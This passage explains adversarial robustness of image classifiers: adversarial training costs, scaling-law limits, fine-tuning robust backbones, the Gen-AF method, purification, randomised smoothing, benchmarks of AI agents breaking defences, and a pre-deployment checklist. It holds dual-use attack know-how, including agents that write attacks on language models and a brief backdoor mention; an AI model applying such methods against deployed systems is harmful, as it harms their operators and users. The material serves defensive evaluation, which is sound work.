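For each batch of training images, the defender first tackles the inner part, which is the attacker's problem, by running PGD to find damaging perturbations. The defender then tackles the outer part by adjusting the weights θ to classify the altered images correctly. The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed.

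This repeated attack, usually ten steps, makes each training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). A one-step attack such as FGSM takes much less computation, but the network can learn to resist only that one step. At 16/255, two versions of one-step training in the 2025 paper on catastrophic overfitting produced networks with 74.61% and 69.20% clean accuracy, but both scored 0.00% under AutoAttack. A developer who checked only clean accuracy, or tested with FGSM again, could miss the failure.

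Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* compares robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The average loss is 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the matches across all the tests are only approximate, and with exact matches alone the CIFAR-100 loss is 14.0 points. *VanillaBench* also compares robust models with the best ordinary classifier of any kind, and the top robust model on ImageNet is 12.2 points behind. This gap is less useful for measuring how much accuracy the defence loses, because the two models differ in much more than adversarial training.

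For a service that classifies 100,000 unaltered images a day, losing 8.5 percentage points of accuracy means 8,500 more mistakes a day, which some users will reasonably consider too many. Training only on ℓ∞ perturbations also gives limited protection against other kinds, as Athalye and colleagues note.

### How far more computing power could take it

Bartoldson and colleagues asked in 2024 whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, then fitted formulas for the loss. With perfect synthetic data, one formula reduces to

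loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate. Adding weights shrinks the first term and adding images shrinks the second, but E remains however large both become.

The formulas suggested that the previous leading network was too large for the amount of data used to train it. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computing, scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the older network, which had 267 million. The largest model in the study reached 73.71%, a record at the time, with 93.68% clean accuracy.

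They also predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. Their best model took a little over 10²¹ calculations, so the prediction extrapolates to almost a billion times as much computation, and it rests on one dataset and one family of networks. The general conclusion that brute force is a poor route seems safe, but the number of years doesn't deserve much weight.

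A test of human accuracy also supports the 90% ceiling. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best model had got wrong. Their average accuracy across all 10,000 images was 90.46%, assuming that people would get the other 7,371 right. The researchers judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because the images no longer clearly showed their original class. Without those images, the model's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

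This was a small study, and its participants knew the project. Their accuracy works out at 64% on the attacked images and about 89% on the clean versions. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, so part of the shortfall from 100% on the attacked images comes from their size and not from the attack.

Since then the record has risen by only 1.6 points, to 75.28%. The MeanSparse model that holds it is probably a modified version of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, because it has the same architecture and almost the same clean accuracy. This small gain fits the prediction of slow progress, but a leaderboard with no entries after 2024 is weak evidence.

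### Whether robustness survives fine-tuning

Few users can afford to train a robust network from scratch, but they can download one. RobustBench distributes its models through a software library that lets users load one by name in a few lines of code. The user then has to adapt the model, which may undo its robustness.

Head-only training should preserve some of a robust backbone's protection. Suppose that no permitted perturbation moves the backbone's features by more than r. If the head's weights for two classes are w₁ and w₂, the gap between their scores can change by at most ‖w₁ − w₂‖ × r. With r = 0.5 and ‖w₁ − w₂‖ = 2, the gap changes by at most 1, so a class that leads by 1.5 stays ahead. Shafahi and colleagues reported in 2019 that classifiers trained on a robust network's frozen features inherit its robustness. Freezing an ordinary backbone also preserves its weaknesses.

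Full fine-tuning on clean images does nothing to keep the network's features stable, so the network may lose robustness as it learns the new task. Shafahi and colleagues kept much of this robustness by penalising changes to the network's original features. Salman and colleagues showed in 2020 that robust ImageNet models often reach higher clean accuracy on new tasks than ordinary ones. Higher accuracy is a good reason to try a robust model, but it doesn't show that the adapted model resists attacks.

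Zheng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning of a robust backbone left users less exposed than LoRA did, but they computed the attack on the public backbone, so their tests don't settle which method is safer. Full fine-tuning moves the user's model away from the attacker's copy, which can weaken this attack even if the model has become easier to fool for someone who has its actual weights. The safer method could therefore depend on whether the user keeps the weights secret or publishes them.

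Continuing adversarial training on the new task is more dependable. In the late-2020 leaderboard, a CIFAR-10 network that started from pre-trained weights scored 54.92% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.04% for the original network of Mądry and colleagues. Their clean accuracy was nearly identical. The pre-trained network also had extra data and a different training recipe, so the gap may not be due entirely to its starting weights.

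Choosing a bigger ordinary backbone is a poor substitute for a defence. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that a tenfold increase in model size lowers attack success by about 13.4% on average, and a tenfold increase in data by about 3.2%. The study used random noise, masks, altered objects and changes of style rather than perturbations optimised against the model. CLIP's huge training set didn't protect it against optimised perturbations. The same study found that adversarial fine-tuning of ResNet-50 models helped with changes of structure but not with changes of colour.

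### Gen-AF, a method for fine-tuning public encoders

*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* addresses attackers who compute universal perturbations on the user's public backbone. The researchers first tried existing defences on a ResNet-18 adapted to traffic signs. When they adversarially trained only the head, the attacks still had an average success rate above 50%, because the attacker had an exact copy of the frozen backbone. Pruning, which deletes the less important weights, barely weakened the attacks until it had removed at least 60% of the weights, which lowered clean accuracy by nearly 30%.

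Training the whole network against attacks gave some robustness but damaged the features that made the backbone useful. Gen-AF is a two-stage method intended to limit that damage.

1. Run PGD on the user's training images to make adversarial versions.
2. Train the whole model on them, with a very small learning rate for the backbone and a normal one for the head. A penalty discourages the training from rearranging the features.
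3. Measure how much each layer contributes to robustness, by disturbing its weights slightly and recording how far the adversarial loss rises.
4. Freeze the layers that matter most for robustness, and train the others on clean images to recover accuracy.

The penalty in step 2 compares relations between images. Let Cᵢⱼ be a number between 0 and 1 that describes how far apart images i and j are in the model's features, relative to the other images, and let Aᵢⱼ be the same number for their adversarial versions. The penalty is

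Σ [ Cᵢⱼ log(Cᵢⱼ/Aᵢⱼ) + (1 − Cᵢⱼ) log((1 − Cᵢⱼ)/(1 − Aᵢⱼ)) ].

If both numbers are 0.5, the pair adds nothing. If the attack changes 0.5 to 0.2, it adds about 0.22. The model therefore learns to keep two dogs close together, and a dog and a lorry apart, even when someone has altered the pictures. (The published formula for the adversarial loss minimises over the perturbation, which would select the least harmful one. The defender needs the maximum.)

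The table shows accuracy under five universal attacks for backbones pre-trained on CIFAR-10. The averages, calculated from the paper's results, cover ten pre-training methods and six tasks.

| Attack | Average accuracy | Weakest backbone | Strongest backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original universal perturbation | 84.0% | 77.3% | 88.3% |
| The same, computed with PGD | 84.6% | 76.4% | 89.6% |
| SSP, which disrupts features | 75.9% | 58.9% | 87.8% |
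| PAP, the first-layer attack | 75.0% | 61.4% | 87.8% |
| AdvEncoder | 78.4% | 65.4% | 87.4% |

These figures are high, but individual results vary widely. Under PAP, accuracy was 99.9% for one backbone on traffic signs and 14.2% for another on a set of ImageNet classes.

Some of the results are also too good to accept without an explanation. With a backbone trained using MoCo v2+, an ordinary fine-tuned model classified 59.7% of clean images correctly on the ImageNet task. The Gen-AF model scored 86.1% on the same task even under attack. Adversarial training normally lowers accuracy, so a gain of 26 points suggests that the two models had different amounts of training or that the two scores were measured on different images.

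The attacks in the table are also easier to resist than some others, because each uses one perturbation for all images, which the attacker computes on the public backbone. Someone who knew that the user had applied Gen-AF could fine-tune a copy in the same way on similar images and attack that copy. Someone with the user's final weights could run PGD on them directly. The table covers neither attack, so its figures only show protection against attackers who don't adapt.

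### Purification and randomised smoothing

Purification changes each image before classification to try to remove the perturbation. It appeals to people who reuse models because it doesn't change the weights. The Gen-AF paper tested nineteen simple transformations, including blur, added noise and JPEG compression. Even at the strongest settings, AdvEncoder succeeded more than 40% of the time against every transformation, and PAP succeeded more than 55% of the time against all except Gaussian blur. Artificial fog and snow also reduced clean accuracy by more than 50% on average, even at the mildest setting.

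A more elaborate purifier uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image and then redraws it step by step. The researchers left this out because training such a model costs more than most users can afford. This purifier also combines randomness with a long loop, two of the features that hide gradients, so an ordinary PGD test is weak evidence of its robustness. Neither form of purification guarantees robustness.

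Randomised smoothing does give one. The user adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability of at least p, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32. The user has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence and not with certainty.

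The guarantee holds only for small changes to the image. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1, or 19 times the radius in the example. Classifying 1,000 noisy copies also takes 1,000 times as much computation as classifying one. An ordinary pre-trained model tends to do badly on noisy images, so the user usually has to fine-tune it on them or remove the noise first.

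### AI agents that break defences

Testing a defence properly used to require an expert. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues measured how well AI agents, which are language models that can run code and revise their attempts, do this work. They collected 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a course for people learning to attack them. An agent succeeded if it reduced a model's accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy.

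The agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, broke 11 of the 51 published implementations and 13 of the 24 exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises but did worse on the published code, where the paper gives its success rate as 13% in the summary but 17% in a chart.

The agents failed mostly at software engineering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 implementations to run in a usable form, and obtained gradients for 22 of them. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. A defence can therefore survive an agent's attack because its code is out of date.

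According to a later version of the benchmark, a combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the published implementations. Agents have also begun to invent methods. *Claudini* (2026) describes an agent that writes new algorithms for attacking language models, though not vision models.

The early-2025 attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. At that price, developers have little excuse for publishing a defence that no agent has tried to break, and there is little to stop attackers from trying. Carlini and colleagues warn that a successful attack in their benchmark doesn't definitively break a defence, because they may have run the defence with poor settings. Still, a robust accuracy measured only with the developers' own attacks now looks more provisional than it did when checking it took an expert several days.

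### What a user can check before deployment

A user who has the finished model's weights can run most of the useful tests without special equipment. The list below starts with the least demanding ones.

1. Identify the weights by their hash or signature. The documentation should also state whether the publisher trained the model against attacks, and at what norm and budget.

2. Fine-tune an ordinary backbone and a robust one on the same images, and compare their clean accuracy. The average loss on ImageNet is a poor guide to any particular task, as a robust CLIP encoder's much larger loss on satellite images showed.

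3. Attack the finished model, including any filter in front of it, with AutoAttack at a stated budget. If the system rounds values, uses randomness or contains a loop, add an attack that works around that step. RobustBench's introductory example loads only 50 images. At an accuracy near 60%, that gives a standard error of about 7 points, compared with 1.5 for 1,000 images.

4. Raise the budget until the attacker can change every pixel completely. Accuracy should fall to almost nothing. If it levels off, as it did in the LLaVA tests, the attack is faulty and the earlier figures are too high.

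5. Compute PAP and the Downstream Transfer Attack on the public backbone and run them against the finished model. Full fine-tuning is no reason to skip this, because the second of these attacks also worked on fully fine-tuned models. If either attack does more damage than the white-box test at the same budget, the white-box test was too weak.

6. Test the changes that an attacker could make in practice. A camera system needs printed patches filmed from several distances, since training against small pixel changes gives little protection against a sticker.

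These attacks are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, and a well-made backdoor such as TransTroj barely lowers clean accuracy. For guarding against backdoors, knowing where the weights came from is more important than any accuracy test.
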